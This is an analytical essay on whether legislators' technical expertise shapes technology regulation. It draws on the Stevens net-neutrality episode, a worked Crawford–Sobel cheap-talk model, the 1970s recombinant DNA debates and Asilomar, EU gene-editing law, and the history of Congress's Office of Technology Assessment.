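# Does legislators' technical expertise change the direction of technology regulation?

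## What the question asks and how it can be tested

Legislatures decide how people may build, sell and use new technologies, and few legislators have worked on those technologies. For decades critics have complained that lawmakers regulate what they do not understand. The latest complaints concern artificial intelligence. In *An aging Congress attempts to regulate AI without using it*, Otterbein, Solender and Kight (2026) reported critics' view that politicians cannot grasp how quickly AI is changing if they never use it. The complaint is often fair, but how lawmakers' ignorance affects the law is much less settled.

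In June 2006, the US Senate's Commerce Committee voted on an amendment about net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all data alike. The committee's chairman, Ted Stevens of Alaska, opposed it in a speech that contained a well-known error. He described the internet as a "series of tubes" and blamed commercial traffic for delaying an e-mail from his staff by days. Heavy traffic slows data by seconds at most, and a message that takes days has usually been stuck on a mail server. The amendment lost on an 11–11 tie, according to *A Series of Tubes* (2006) in the California weekly Bohemian. *Senate Telecom Overseer Not Plugged In to Web* (2006), in the Los Angeles Times, reported that some of the bill's opponents portrayed Stevens as a Luddite doing the bidding of phone and cable companies that wanted to charge websites for faster delivery.

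It is hard to say whether Stevens's mistake about e-mail changed the result. A tie sinks an amendment, so his vote was enough to defeat this one. But he also objected to the amendment simply because it was regulation, and ten other senators voted as he did, so he might have voted the same way even if he had understood e-mail perfectly.

### Three rival answers

On one account, legislators' ignorance of technology makes rules too strict. A legislator who cannot tell which part of a technology does the harm may ban all of it, or demand something engineers cannot deliver without breaking something else. In *Building Science and Technology Expertise in Congress* (2023), Maya Kornberg and Martha Kinsella of the Brennan Center, a policy institute at New York University's law school, give the example of a bill that legislators drafted in 2016. It would in effect have banned end-to-end encryption,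 which scrambles a message so that only the sender and recipient can read it.

Others argue that ignorance makes rules too loose, because lawmakers who cannot write a workable rule or judge a warning about unintended consequences do not regulate. Congress held prominent hearings on social media in 2018 and passed no data privacy law in the five years that followed. The Brennan Center partly blames lobbyists, who made dubious claims that such laws would backfire.

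The remaining answer is that lawmakers who do not understand a technology adopt the regulated industry's account of which problem needs solving, what the words in the bill mean, and which options are realistic. The effect of this industry framing depends on what the industry wants, so ignorance does not by itself make regulation stricter or looser. The industry often wants a looser rule, though an established firm may welcome a strict one that its smaller rivals cannot afford to meet. Industry framing can also affect public spending. Between 2005 and 2011, Congress spent nearly $1 billion on a "virtual fence" of sensors, radars and cameras that Boeing built along the border. The fence never worked properly. Evidence of trouble was available by 2007, but Congress apparently relied on Boeing's testimony that year that the fence would use proven technology.

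These cases illustrate the three answers but don't test them well. The Brennan Center chose its examples to support its argument for more technical staff in Congress, and each outcome could have had other causes. For instance, disagreement between the parties can stop a privacy bill that everyone involved understands.

### Where expertise sits and what it can change

Technical expertise means working knowledge of how a technology functions. Legislators may have it themselves, for example if they were engineers or physicians before winning a seat. Their staff may also have it. In the US Congress, every member employs personal staff, and each committee has separate staff for each party. Nonpartisan support agencies that serve the whole legislature, such as the Congressional Research Service and the Government Accountability Office, may have it too.

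Where the expert works matters because it determines whom the expert answers to. Members with expertise have their own politics, and a committee aide works for one party. A support agency analyst works for all members but cannot introduce a bill. All three work inside the legislature, while lobbyists, think tanks and universities can only advise from outside. Congressional staff seem to care about the difference. In a 2016 survey cited by the Brennan Center, 81 percent of senior staff called access to high-quality nonpartisan expertise "very important" and 24 percent were "very satisfied" with what they had. Another study found that even the staff with the most pronounced ideological views trusted support agencies twice as much as outside sources on their own side. Few staff are deep specialists themselves, and about 2 percent hold a PhD.

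Legislators can cast uninformed votes because they lack time rather than technical expertise. *Legislating while Learning*, a political science dissertation (Zelizer 2018), recalls that West Virginia legislators who meant to give teachers a smaller raise passed the wrong version of the bill and gave them the full one. Those legislators needed time to read the bill, and technical expertise would not have helped. Zelizer argues more broadly that modern policy is too complex for any individual to master, so a law that looks ignorant should raise questions about the institution before the individual legislator. An institution's staff, time, money and expertise together make up its legislative capacity.

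Legislators' expertise can change a law's direction, scope or technical fit. Direction is whether the law moves toward stricter or looser control. Scope is which people, products or activities it covers. A 2021 US tax provision had a problem of scope because its definition of a cryptocurrency "broker" arguably reached people with no customers to report on. Technical fit is whether those the law covers can comply, and whether the rule reaches the harm it targets. In 2009 Congress paid for the digitization of medical records, a federal investment of $30 billion, but did not address how hospitals would transfer the records to one another. That omission was a problem of fit rather than strictness, and it slowed the whole program.

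Public argument tends to confuse a bill's strictness with its scope and feasibility. People who call a bill "too strict" often mean that it covers the wrong people or that nobody could obey it. A technical adviser might fix either problem and leave the law as demanding as its sponsors wanted.

### Advice from an interested party

The standard economic model of expert advice does not predict that a legislature which depends on industry for its information will be too lenient. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models an adviser who knows the facts and a decision maker who does not. Their interests differ somewhat, and both know this. The adviser can say anything without penalty.

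Suppose the adviser is a firm and the decision maker is a legislator who must choose how lenient a rule should be, on a scale from 0 (a ban) to 1 (no control). The right level depends on technical facts that only the firm knows. To the legislator, every level on the scale is equally likely to be right. The legislator wants the right level, and the firm always wants a level 0.05 higher. Each side's loss is proportional to the square of the distance between the chosen level and the one it wants.

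The firm cannot credibly report exact figures. If the legislator took every report at face value, the firm would add 0.05 to each one, and the legislator would learn to discount the reports until exact figures meant nothing. Vague messages can still be credible, because a firm that wants to exaggerate then has to exaggerate by a lot. Suppose the firm can say only that the right level is low, middling or high. Near the border between "low" and "middling", it is tempted to claim "middling", but it will tell the truth if that claim would move the rule much further than it wants.

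A lecturer in a game theory course on MIT OpenCourseWare derives the exact borders. At each border the firm must be indifferent between the two neighboring messages, so its favorite level, the border plus 0.05, must lie halfway between the two rules those messages would produce. Each range must therefore be longer than the one below it by four times the firm's bias, or 0.2 here. With three messages, the lengths x, x + 0.2 and x + 0.4 must add up to 1, so x is about 0.13. A fourth message cannot work because the extra lengths alone (0.2, 0.4 and 0.6) would add up to more than the whole scale.

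| What the firm conveys | Where the right level lies | Rule the legislator sets | Largest possible error, either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Low" | 0 to 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| "Middling" | 0.13 to 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.17 |
| "High" | 0.47 to 1 | 0.73 | 0.27 |

The first border can serve as a check. When the right level is 0.13, the firm would like 0.18, which is about halfway between 0.07 and 0.30.

The average rule in this equilibrium is 0.5, which is also the average right level. The legislator picks the middle of the range that the message leaves open, so the rule is too strict as often as it is too lenient. But the legislator loses precision, with a typical (root-mean-square) error of about 0.13, compared with zero with a perfectly loyal expert and 0.29 with no advice. The loss is greater when the firm asks for leniency, because that request reveals only that the right level is somewhere in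 roughly the upper half of the scale. A firm that concedes the need for a tight rule reveals more, because it is speaking against its own interest.

The larger the bias, the less the firm can convey. Below 1/12 three messages are possible, between 1/12 and 1/4 only two, and from 1/4 upward the legislator can do no better than ignore the firm and always set 0.5. The legislator may also ignore the firm when the bias is small, and the three-message case is only the most informative possible outcome. Sobel and Crawford proved the general result that advice becomes more informative as the two sides' interests converge. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) identifies incorrect statements in the original proof and gives a correct proof of the same theorem.

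All this assumes a legislator who allows for the firm's interest. One who simply believes the firm will enact its figure, which is 0.05 too high, so the law will be about 0.05 too lenient every time. This lean toward industry comes from ignorance about the adviser, not about the technology. The trusting legislator is still more accurate, with an error of 0.05 against the wary legislator's typical 0.13, and remains so until the firm's bias reaches roughly 0.3 on this scale. Voters might still prefer the wary legislator's less accurate law if they object to errors that always favor the same party.

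The model leaves out important features of a real legislature. It has only one adviser and places every policy on a line from strict to lenient, but laws also differ in scope and technical fit. It also requires the legislator to choose a policy, whereas a real legislature can delay. A new technology usually has no specific rule yet, so delay caused by confusion tends to keep regulation loose, even if confusion does not make the laws that pass any looser.

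### Lobbying as a subsidy

The model also assumes that the firm is trying to change the legislator's mind, but researchers since the 1960s have found that lobbyists spend most of their time on legislators who already agree with them. *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (Hall and Deardorff, 2006) offers an explanation. Legislators have limited hours and staff for the many issues they care about, so lobbyists who know a few of those issues well supply their allies with policy analysis, political intelligence and labor. This help lets the allies get more done on goals they already share with the lobbyists.

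Hall and Deardorff compare this to a matching grant, in which the recipient must put in resources to draw on the gift. A lobbyist brings a good idea for an amendment, and the legislator likes it and tells an aide to drop everything and work on it with the lobbyist. The shared cause advances, but the aide's other work is delayed. They conclude that representation can suffer "without individual representatives being compromised". The legislator has sold nothing and may have heard nothing false, since a lobbyist has little reason to mislead an ally. The distortion arises because some groups can afford to give this help and others cannot.

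For technology, this account makes a different prediction from the advice model. Errors would favor whichever side can pay for more specialists, and they would appear more in which bills get written and how well than in how members vote. Explaining the technology to members would then do little by itself. The two scholars remark in a footnote that legislators lack the capacity to use information more than they lack information itself. In-house staff would help by supplying labor to members whom no lobbyist subsidizes.

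Hall and Deardorff expect persuasion when a legislator has only a weak preference, a public vote is coming and the outcome is in doubt, a combination they consider uncommon. It may be more common with new technologies, on which many members have not yet taken a side. If so, both mechanisms could operate on the same bill, with lobbyists trying to persuade undecided members while helping allies with the drafting.

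### A test for each case

A case can help distinguish the rival answers only if it shows what lawmakers believed about the technology, what was technically wrong with that belief, who had informed them, whether the resulting error made the law too strict or too loose, and what changed once someone with expertise got involved. An embarrassing quotation alone does not establish all of this. Corrections should mostly loosen bills if ignorance makes law too strict, and tighten them if it makes law too loose. If industry framing determines the direction, the bill should match what the informants wanted and change when lawmakers hear from someone else.

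The Stevens episode does poorly on this test. His belief and his error are on record, and the vote went against regulation. But his critics only suspected who had informed him, and the public correction came after the vote, so it could not have changed the outcome.

Lawmakers may now also be getting information from AI chatbots. Stan (2026), in *AI-drafted bills take longer to fix than to write*, reported that congressional staff were using Claude and ChatGPT to draft legislation, and that the lawyers who prepare bills for Congress spent longer fixing those drafts than writing their own.

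Even a well-documented case can mislead, partly because of how people come to remember it. Stevens's speech became famous because Public Knowledge, an advocacy group on the other side of the net neutrality dispute, posted the audio. Years later, Gizmodo listed it among the "most-referenced" examples of an old politician struggling with technology. Opponents publicize blunders that help their cause, but members who understand just as little and vote in silence leave nothing to post, and nobody circulates recordings of a competent technical markup. A collection of famous blunders can therefore show that ignorance exists, but it provides almost no evidence of how often ignorance changes a law or in which direction.

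An engineer in a legislature differs from a lawyer in training, and probably also in party, district, former employer and friends, any of which could explain a difference in votes. Legislators who receive information are not a random group either, because, as Zelizer points out, party leaders and committees choose when to share what they know. The Brennan Center cites a study in which bills that used the language of research were 2.2 times as likely as others to get out of committee. The evidence might have persuaded committees, but it might equally be that the sponsors had better staff and more influence, so they wrote better bills and knew how to move them. Field experiments that assign briefings to legislators at random remove this problem for the briefings, but expertise is still tied to the careers and loyalties of the people who have it.

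The last difficulty is that words such as "too strict" presuppose a standard. A police chief and a cryptographer can agree on every technical fact about the 2016 encryption draft and still disagree about whether it went too far, because they weigh investigations and security differently. Technical fit is easier to judge, because how much regulation someone wants does not affect whether a company can do what a law demands, or whether a definition covers people its sponsors never meant to cover. The fairest available way to judge direction is usually by the lawmakers' own standard, as shown by the purpose they declared and by whether they changed the text after someone explained how the technology worked.

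## Genetic engineering laws, from 1973 to gene editing

Biologists who worked on genetic engineering were the first to ask for controls on it, and specialists wrote the first strict rules. This history fits poorly with the idea that lawmakers overregulate what they do not understand.

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut and join DNA, the molecule that carries genes. Bacteria make restriction enzymes, proteins that each cut DNA at a particular short sequence. One of them, EcoRI, leaves "sticky" ends that attach to any other DNA the same enzyme has cut, whatever species it came from. A researcher can therefore splice a foreign gene into a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy and sometimes pass to one another. The researcher then puts the spliced molecule, called recombinant DNA, into a bacterium, whose descendants carry the new gene and may make the protein it encodes, such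 as insulin.

The usual host for recombinant DNA was *Escherichia coli*, which also lives in the human gut. In 1971 Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, was preparing to join bacterial genes to SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumors in hamsters, and planned to put the hybrid into *E. coli* later. A microbiologist at another laboratory telephoned to object, and Berg put off that step, according to Donald Fredrickson's *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991). Fredrickson was writing about a dispute he had taken part in. From 1975 he directed the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, and he spent much of the next few years on the dispute.

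Alarm spread in June 1973, after Herbert Boyer told a conference that his group had joined two plasmids carrying resistance to different antibiotics. Sheldon Krimsky reports this in *Genetic Alchemy* (1982), based on the recollection of Maxine Singer, a molecular biologist at NIH. The participants asked the National Academy of Sciences to study the danger, and the academy turned to Berg. In July 1974 his committee called on scientists everywhere to defer two kinds of experiment. One kind would give bacteria antibiotic resistance or toxins that they did not naturally have. The other would link DNA from tumor viruses or other animal viruses to plasmids or to other viral DNA. The committee had no evidence of harm, but it argued that the experiments should wait until scientists could estimate the risk or reliably keep the organisms from spreading.

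### Asilomar and the NIH guidelines

About 150 people, nearly all molecular biologists, met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference center on the California coast, to decide how the work could resume. They knew much less about epidemics than about genes. Ephraim Anderson, a British bacteriologist who had dealt with outbreaks of intestinal infection, asked the members of one panel whether they had handled organisms that cause epidemics, and they admitted that they had too little experience. Anderson and a colleague also presented evidence that K-12, the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, was unlikely to pass plasmids to other gut bacteria, but the debate moved too fast for people to weigh such points properly.

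On the third evening a panel of lawyers described negligence suits and suggested that the secretary of labor might end up with final authority over the rules. Fredrickson writes that this made the scientists more determined to finish the job themselves. The next day all but four or five of them voted for a statement that let most experiments proceed, with stricter safeguards for those presumed to be riskier.

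NIH's new Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee adopted the statement as interim rules a day later, and NIH issued full guidelines in June 1976. These set four levels of physical containment, from P1 to P4. The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* describes P1 as suitable for organisms that scientists considered harmless, and P4 as a laboratory with airlocks, elaborate ventilation and protective clothing. The scientists also wanted biological containment, using strains of *E. coli* so disabled that they would die almost at once outside the test tube, as Time's *Doomsday* (1977) explained.

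At first, the guidelines bound only scientists with NIH money. Other federal agencies soon imposed them on the researchers they funded, and most companies complied, though no law required them to. Senator Edward Kennedy of Massachusetts, who held hearings two months after Asilomar, objected that the scientists there had been making public policy in private. His complaint was about who should decide, so a briefing on bacterial genetics could not have answered it.

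### The Cambridge board

The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, acted on recombinant DNA before Congress did. Harvard planned a special laboratory for the research there, and in July 1976 the council voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on P3 and P4 experiments, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*. Mayor Alfred Vellucci warned that something "such as a Frankenstein" might crawl out of the laboratory, Time reported. The council also asked for a review board and later extended the moratorium while the board worked.

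In a City of Cambridge memo (1976), the city manager, James Sullivan, explained how he had picked the members of the lay board. He rejected a board of advocates and neutral citizens because the advocates would spend their time trying to sway the others. He rejected a board of scientists because scientists were the ones in dispute, and he doubted that he could find knowledgeable ones without fixed views. He instead appointed residents, including a nun who was secretary to a hospital's board of directors, a former mayor, a structural engineer, a public health nurse and a physician certified in infectious diseases. The physician gave the board knowledge of infectious disease that NIH had lacked. Fredrickson conceded in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that the molecular biologists who wrote the guidelines should have consulted experts on infection.

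The members read the NIH guidelines and the arguments of both camps, and questioned scientists from each camp for several months. Sullivan had authorized them to hire consultants with his approval, to ask for laboratory plans, and to request reports from the biohazard committees at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Krimsky sat on the board. In January 1977 the board recommended that P3 research go ahead under the NIH guidelines, with some additions, and in February the council agreed. George Wald, a Harvard biologist who opposed the research, and Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biochemist who supported it, both praised the board. Wald told The Harvard Crimson that it had done a "highly successful job educating itself".

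Learning the science moved the board only part of the way to the scientists' position. Its conclusion was more permissive than the moratorium but slightly stricter than NIH's rules, partly in ways that protected laboratory workers, who had not been represented at Asilomar. The National Library of Medicine notes that Cambridge required the universities' biohazard committees to include technicians' representatives and required safety training for those doing the work.

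### The bills in Congress

Members of Congress introduced twelve bills on recombinant DNA in 1977 and 1978. Some would have stopped all such research until the risks were assessed, and others would have required laboratories to get licenses.

Kennedy's bill, S. 1217, began as a Carter administration proposal to extend the NIH guidelines to all laboratories, but he rewrote it radically. According to Fields's *Scientists Fight Senate DNA Bill*, his version would have created a national commission of 11 members, six of whom had to be non-biologists. The commission would have licensed and inspected laboratories, with fines of up to $10,000 a day for each violation, as Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain* described it. Towns could have set stricter rules.

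Representative Paul Rogers of Florida led the effort in the House. In 1978 he and the committee chairman, Harley Staggers, sponsored a bill to apply NIH's containment rules to everyone for two years, under the secretary of health, education and welfare. A town that wanted stricter rules would need the secretary's permission. This displacement of state or local law by federal law, called preemption, became the main point of dispute.

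In the spring of 1977, many scientists urged Congress to set uniform national rules for universities and industry, Fields reported. They turned against the bills once they saw the details. Fredrickson recalls that in February 1977 NIH invited scientific leaders to read passages from the proposed legislation, including the heavy penalties. Harvard and two other universities formed a group called "Friends of DNA", which mailed a monthly newsletter to about 75 universities and hired a lobbyist, according to Susan Chira's *Red Tape and DNA* (1978).

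Harvard wanted strong preemption because of its trouble with Cambridge, and it withdrew its support for Rogers's bill when an amendment weakened that clause. Staggers then asked a Harvard lobbyist to draft a replacement. Congressional staff said the lobbyist's draft contained procedural errors, so Rogers wrote another, which restored strong preemption. This fits Hall and Deardorff's description of lobbying, in which an outside group supplies labor to a legislator, although Rogers had to redo the work.

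The scientists also had new evidence. At a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977, researchers shared what they knew about K-12 and rejected the idea that inserted DNA could turn it into an epidemic pathogen. In October, one of the scientists who had called for the 1974 pause wrote that more than three years of experience had changed his assessment of the risks. He added that infection experts almost unanimously agreed about K-12.

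Both bills cleared committee but neither reached the floor, according to *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (1982) by Judith Johnson of the Congressional Research Service. The reassuring evidence made many members less interested in a law, and those who still wanted one disagreed about preemption. Aides told Chira that many influential senators rejected Kennedy's position on local control and that his bill would probably not pass without a preemption clause. By May 1978 Kennedy and Senator Adlai Stevenson were asking the health department to impose the NIH guidelines under an existing public health statute, but the department's lawyers thought this might exceed its authority.

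Stevenson tried again in 1980 with a bill that would only have required companies and others not covered by the guidelines to notify the government of their work. Congress did not act on it. Through the 1980s, federal agencies regulated biotechnology under older laws, while Congress's Office of Technology Assessment reported on the field.

### Better information or a successful lobby?

Later events largely suggest that Congress nearly overreacted and that better information stopped it. NIH loosened its guidelines in January 1979 and exempted most research using E. coli K-12 in 1981. According to the National Library of Medicine, nobody inadvertently produced a new epidemic pathogen in three decades of recombinant DNA research. LeRoy Walters, an ethicist who served on the NIH advisory committee, wrote in the foreword to Fredrickson's memoir that Asilomar and the guidelines probably set research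 back by two or three years at most. He still thought the caution was reasonable given what was known in 1975.

Critics at the time thought scientists were talking their way out of regulation. Wald said that some pioneers of the research sat on the boards of companies that hoped to profit from it. Jonathan King, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Chira that NIH was weakening its guidelines "without any scientific criteria whatsoever". He had some grounds for this, since NIH published its plan for a risk assessment program in April 1979, three months after the looser rules took effect. Its scientists had already planned one direct experiment, however, which an opponent sued to block. Susan Wright, in her history *Molecular Politics* (1994), argued that the scientists' meetings had concentrated on whether K-12 could start an epidemic, the question with the most reassuring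 answer. She argued that they gave less attention to the risks to laboratory workers, or to what might happen when researchers moved on to other organisms.

Crawford and Sobel's model of advice helps to weigh what the scientists told Congress. Their warning in 1974 delayed their own experiments, so lawmakers had good reason to believe it. Their reassurance in 1977 served their interests, so it deserved less trust unless people with less at stake agreed. To a fair extent, specialists in infection did. They had not built their careers on gene splicing, though many also depended on NIH grants. Governments in other industrialized countries also relaxed their rules at roughly the same time.

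The scientists were probably right about K-12, but that does not fully explain why the bills died. Universities wanted a statute on their own terms, and they might have got one if Kennedy had given way on local control. The exaggerated fear started with molecular biologists working outside their own specialty, not with ignorant legislators, and Congress adopted it from them.

The profession did not get everything it asked for, either. In 1981 David Baltimore, a member of Berg's 1974 committee, proposed with a colleague to make the guidelines voluntary. NIH's advisory committee had by then added more non-biologists. In February 1982 the committee voted 17–3 to keep the rules mandatory for institutions with NIH funding.

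### Europe's statutes and gene editing

European legislators did pass laws. In 1990 the European Community adopted two directives, one on modified organisms in laboratories and factories and the other on their release into the environment. In 2001 the EU replaced the release directive with a stricter one. Whether its rules apply depends on how an organism was made. A genetically modified organism (GMO) needs a risk assessment and an authorization before it can be sold. The directive exempts mutagenesis, an older method in which breeders cause random mutations with radiation or chemicals and keep the useful ones.

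Gene editing upset this arrangement. CRISPR, which Emmanuelle Charpentier and Jennifer Doudna described in 2012, lets a breeder change a chosen spot in a plant's own DNA without adding a foreign gene. It can produce a plant that could also have arisen by chance. In July 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that organisms from the new mutagenesis techniques fall under the GMO law, because the law's exemption for mutagenesis covers only methods with a long safety record. A plant with one deliberate change therefore needed full authorization, even though plants with many random changes from radiation were exempt.

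The rules fit the technology poorly, but that is hard to blame on ignorance in 2001, since the tool did not exist. A better-advised legislature might have included a way to update the rules. NIH's first guidelines also lacked one, and they stayed practically frozen for two and a half years until the agency added a procedure for revising them.

The European Commission's chief scientific advisers recommended in November 2018 that the EU revise the law to base regulation on the features of the final product rather than the technique. In 2020 the European Food Safety Authority found no new hazards, compared with conventional breeding, in simple edits that add no foreign DNA. The Commission proposed a new law in July 2023, and the Parliament and the Council adopted it on June 17, 2026.

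Legislators followed most of this advice. Category 1 plants, whose changes conventional breeding could have produced, are exempt from the GMO rules after an official check. Category 2 plants, with larger changes, still need a risk assessment and an authorization. But at the Parliament's request, plants that tolerate herbicides or produce insecticides cannot enter category 1, according to Europe Sun's *EP adopts new genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation*. Conventional breeding can also produce herbicide tolerance, so the exclusion does not follow from the principle behind category 1. It makes more sense as a judgment about pesticide use in farming, the kind of choice voters elect legislators to make. Lawmakers also barred gene-edited plants from organic production, according to ISAAA's *European Parliament Approves New Rules for Genomic Techniques in Agriculture*.

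Neither supporters nor critics of gene editing are fully satisfied with the law. *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU* (Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, 2026) lists these exclusions among the reform's limits and notes that the EU still has no such pathway for farm animals or microorganisms. Inf'OGM, a French site critical of GMOs, sees the law, which the Parliament passed despite fierce opposition, as deregulating most new GMOs.

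The regulation entered into force on July 16, 2026 and will apply from July 17, 2028. Until then, gene-edited plants remain under the old rules. The European Commission collected evidence in September for the detailed acts that will govern the official check. It also scheduled a conference in Brussels on December 3 about implementing the regulation.

By then, ten years will have passed since the court's ruling. In the United States, Congress did not act, which left company laboratories under no legal duty. In Europe, slow lawmaking kept a strict rule in place after the Commission's advisers had recommended changing it. Delay preserves existing rules and leads to looser regulation only where there are none.

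### A physician's bill on risky research

After the COVID-19 pandemic, the US Senate took up dangerous experiments again, and this time the legislator who wanted tighter control had medical training. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican and eye surgeon, sponsors the Risky Research Review Act. It would create an independent Life Sciences Research Security Board to oversee federal funding of gain-of-function research and other high-risk work (*Dr. Rand Paul Reintroduces Bipartisan Risky Research Review Act*, 2025). Gain-of-function experiments can make a pathogen more transmissible or able to infect new hosts.

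The Senate's homeland security committee approved a first version 8–1 in September 2024, after Paul revised it with the Democratic chairman, Gary Peters, according to AAMC's *Senate Committee Advances Risky Research Review Act*. That version never had a floor vote. The committee approved the current version 11–2 in July 2025, with two Democrats opposed, Herrin reported in *Senate Committee Advances Risky Research and Royalty Transparency Bills*. In March 2026 it was still on the Senate calendar.

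Paul's training as an eye surgeon may have helped him follow the virology, but the two fields are far apart, and Asilomar had already shown that expertise can transfer badly even between neighboring fields. None of the ten committee colleagues who voted with him in 2025 was a physician, so something other than medical training must explain their votes.

Politics is an obvious possible explanation for Rand Paul's bill, although several Democrats voted for it and Peters had helped to write the earlier version. Research in Wuhan, China, before the pandemic inspired the bill, according to the Washington Examiner's *Rand Paul pandemic research bill breezes through Senate homeland security committee* (2025), and the pandemic's origin has become a partisan subject. In July 2026 Anthony Fauci, the former head of the US infectious disease institute, invoked his right to silence dozens of times before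 a Republican-led Senate committee, according to the Associated Press's *Fauci repeatedly invokes the Fifth Amendment in a contentious Senate committee hearing* (2026).

The bill's central idea also predates the dispute over COVID-19. In the 1970s Erwin Chargaff, a prominent biochemist, objected that an agency that pays for research should not also regulate it, and Kennedy's commission would have separated the two jobs. Paul, a physician, would give nongovernmental scientists seats on his board, whereas Kennedy wanted a majority of non-biologists, so on that point Paul's bill relies more on experts. Separating the effect of training from the effect of party would require a vote that included physicians from both parties, and this committee had only one physician.

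## Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, 1972 to 1995

Congress already employed its own technical analysts when it took up the recombinant DNA bills in 1977. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), a small agency that worked only for Congress, studied the likely benefits and harms of new technologies so that members could weigh them before voting. Its record is the longest American test of whether in-house technical expertise changes what a legislature does.

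Members wanted the office mainly because they distrusted the executive branch. In the 1960s federal agencies were asking for money for projects such as a supersonic airliner and an antimissile system, and Congress had few ways to check the agencies' claims. Senator Edward Bartlett of Alaska complained in 1963 that committees often got their expert advice from the same scientists who had conceived a program and would spend its money. Here the biased adviser in Crawford and Sobel's model is a government agency instead of a firm.

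Emilio Daddario, the Connecticut Democrat who led the effort in the House, originally wanted a broader office that would give early warning of technology's side effects, especially on the environment. According to Kunkle's *New Challenge or the Past Revisited?* (1995), critics in industry called the idea "technology harassment", and its supporters responded by promising an office that would only inform Congress. The House passed the bill 256–118 in February 1972, with Republicans voting 76 for and 79 against. President Nixon signed it that October, and the office opened in early 1974 with Daddario as its director.

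### From a request to a report

A board of six senators and six representatives governed the office, with three from each party in each chamber. The House bill originally gave the president four appointments to the board. Jack Brooks, a Texas Democrat, persuaded the House to remove them because he thought they would give the White House control.

A study usually began when a committee chair asked for one. According to *Science and Congress*, a 2004 history of the agency in The New Atlantis, the office also wanted the agreement of the committee's senior minority member and usually consulted other committees with a claim to the subject. Some requests were the analysts' own ideas. *Reassessing the Office of Technology Assessment* (Warner, 1984), a critique for the conservative Heritage Foundation, quoted a Senate aide who said the office was continually "lobbying" legislators to ask for studies.

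The board then had to approve the project. Its meetings lasted less than an hour on average, because staff had usually settled disagreements beforehand. A team of about three analysts hired contractors and convened an advisory panel of 12 to 20 people, who typically included scientists, engineers and representatives of industry, labor and consumer groups. The panel met about three times to criticize the work. Its members did not have to agree and could not veto the text. Up to 100 outside reviewers might also comment on a draft.

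The team decided which criticisms to accept, but it had to send the director a memo with the final draft, listing the main objections and its replies. The board saw both documents before it approved publication. A full assessment took about 18 months, ran to 200 or 300 pages and cost around $500,000.

After its first study, the office stopped recommending policies and instead described several options and the likely consequences of each. The National Academies, by contrast, usually require their expert panels to agree on a recommendation. Some members of Congress wanted more direction. George Brown, a California Democrat on the board, said in Reppert's *OTA Emerges as Nonpartisan Player* (1988) that the office should at least have the opportunity to name the best option.

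Crawford and Sobel's legislator has the disadvantage of hearing from only one adviser. OTA's process addressed this by having a manufacturer's representative make claims in front of a union official and an independent engineer who could dispute them. The process could not remove the analysts' own biases, and the results depended heavily on whom they invited.

The office cost little by federal standards. Its annual appropriation grew from $2 million in fiscal 1974 to $21.3 million in fiscal 1995, about 1 percent of what Congress spent on itself. From the mid-1980s the law capped its permanent staff at 143, but in a busy year it drew on 1,500 to 2,000 outside experts and interested parties. The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* (2020) puts the office's lifetime output at about 750 publications, including background papers and workshop proceedings. Only a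 few hundred were book-length assessments.

### From patronage to neutrality

In the early years, several board members placed their own aides on the office's staff. Edward Kennedy, the board's first chairman, became chairman again in 1977, while he was sponsoring the main Senate bill on recombinant DNA. Daddario, the office's director, resigned that May. Marjorie Holt, a Republican board member, quit a week later and complained that Kennedy dominated the office. News reports claimed that he had pushed Daddario out to make room for a longtime aide. Kennedy denied trying to take over, and Daddario later denied that anyone had forced him out. Whether or not the reports were true, the office could hardly have given neutral advice on genetic engineering that year.

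The next director, Russell Peterson, was a chemist and a former Republican governor of Delaware. He insisted on controlling hiring and ended the patronage, even after a senator privately threatened to halve his budget. He then drew up his own list of subjects to study, based partly on suggestions from more than 5,000 outsiders. The committee chairs on the board saw the list as competition for their own requests. Senator Orrin Hatch of Utah objected that it included population growth and contraception. Peterson left in early 1979, after just over a year.

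John Gibbons, a physicist who ran the office from 1979 to 1993, surveyed committees every year about what they needed, curbed cost overruns and kept the office out of most partisan fights. In 1991 a joint project of the American Enterprise Institute and the Brookings Institution, two Washington think tanks, described the office as "considered highly credible by members of both parties", as quoted in Cato Unbound's *The Political Economy of Expertise* (2019).

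The political scientist Bruce Bimber, in *The Politics of Expertise in Congress* (1996), explains the office's neutrality as a strategy for survival. Experts who work for a president gain influence by supporting what he wants. Experts who work for Congress answer to two parties and dozens of committees, and today's minority may control their budget after the next election, so they are safest if they give no side a reason to attack them. On this view, the analysts could have strong opinions and still produce balanced reports, because Congress would punish them for unbalanced ones.

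### The missile-defense paper

The office departed from its usual caution in 1984. A year earlier, President Reagan had proposed the Strategic Defense Initiative, a shield against nuclear missiles that critics called "Star Wars". The office hired Ashton Carter, an MIT physicist and future secretary of defense, to judge whether lasers and other beam weapons in space could provide such a shield. Two senators on the Foreign Relations Committee, the Republican Larry Pressler and the Democrat Paul Tsongas, asked the office to publish his findings before a hearing that April.

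In *Directed Energy Missile Defense in Space* (1984), Carter concluded that space-based directed energy weapons had almost no prospect of providing a perfect or near-perfect defense, and that neither the public nor the government should plan on one. On June 4 the deputy secretary of defense asked Gibbons to withdraw the paper, citing technical errors. Gibbons sent the paper and the Pentagon's criticisms to three outside reviewers, who told him to let it stand, and he did.

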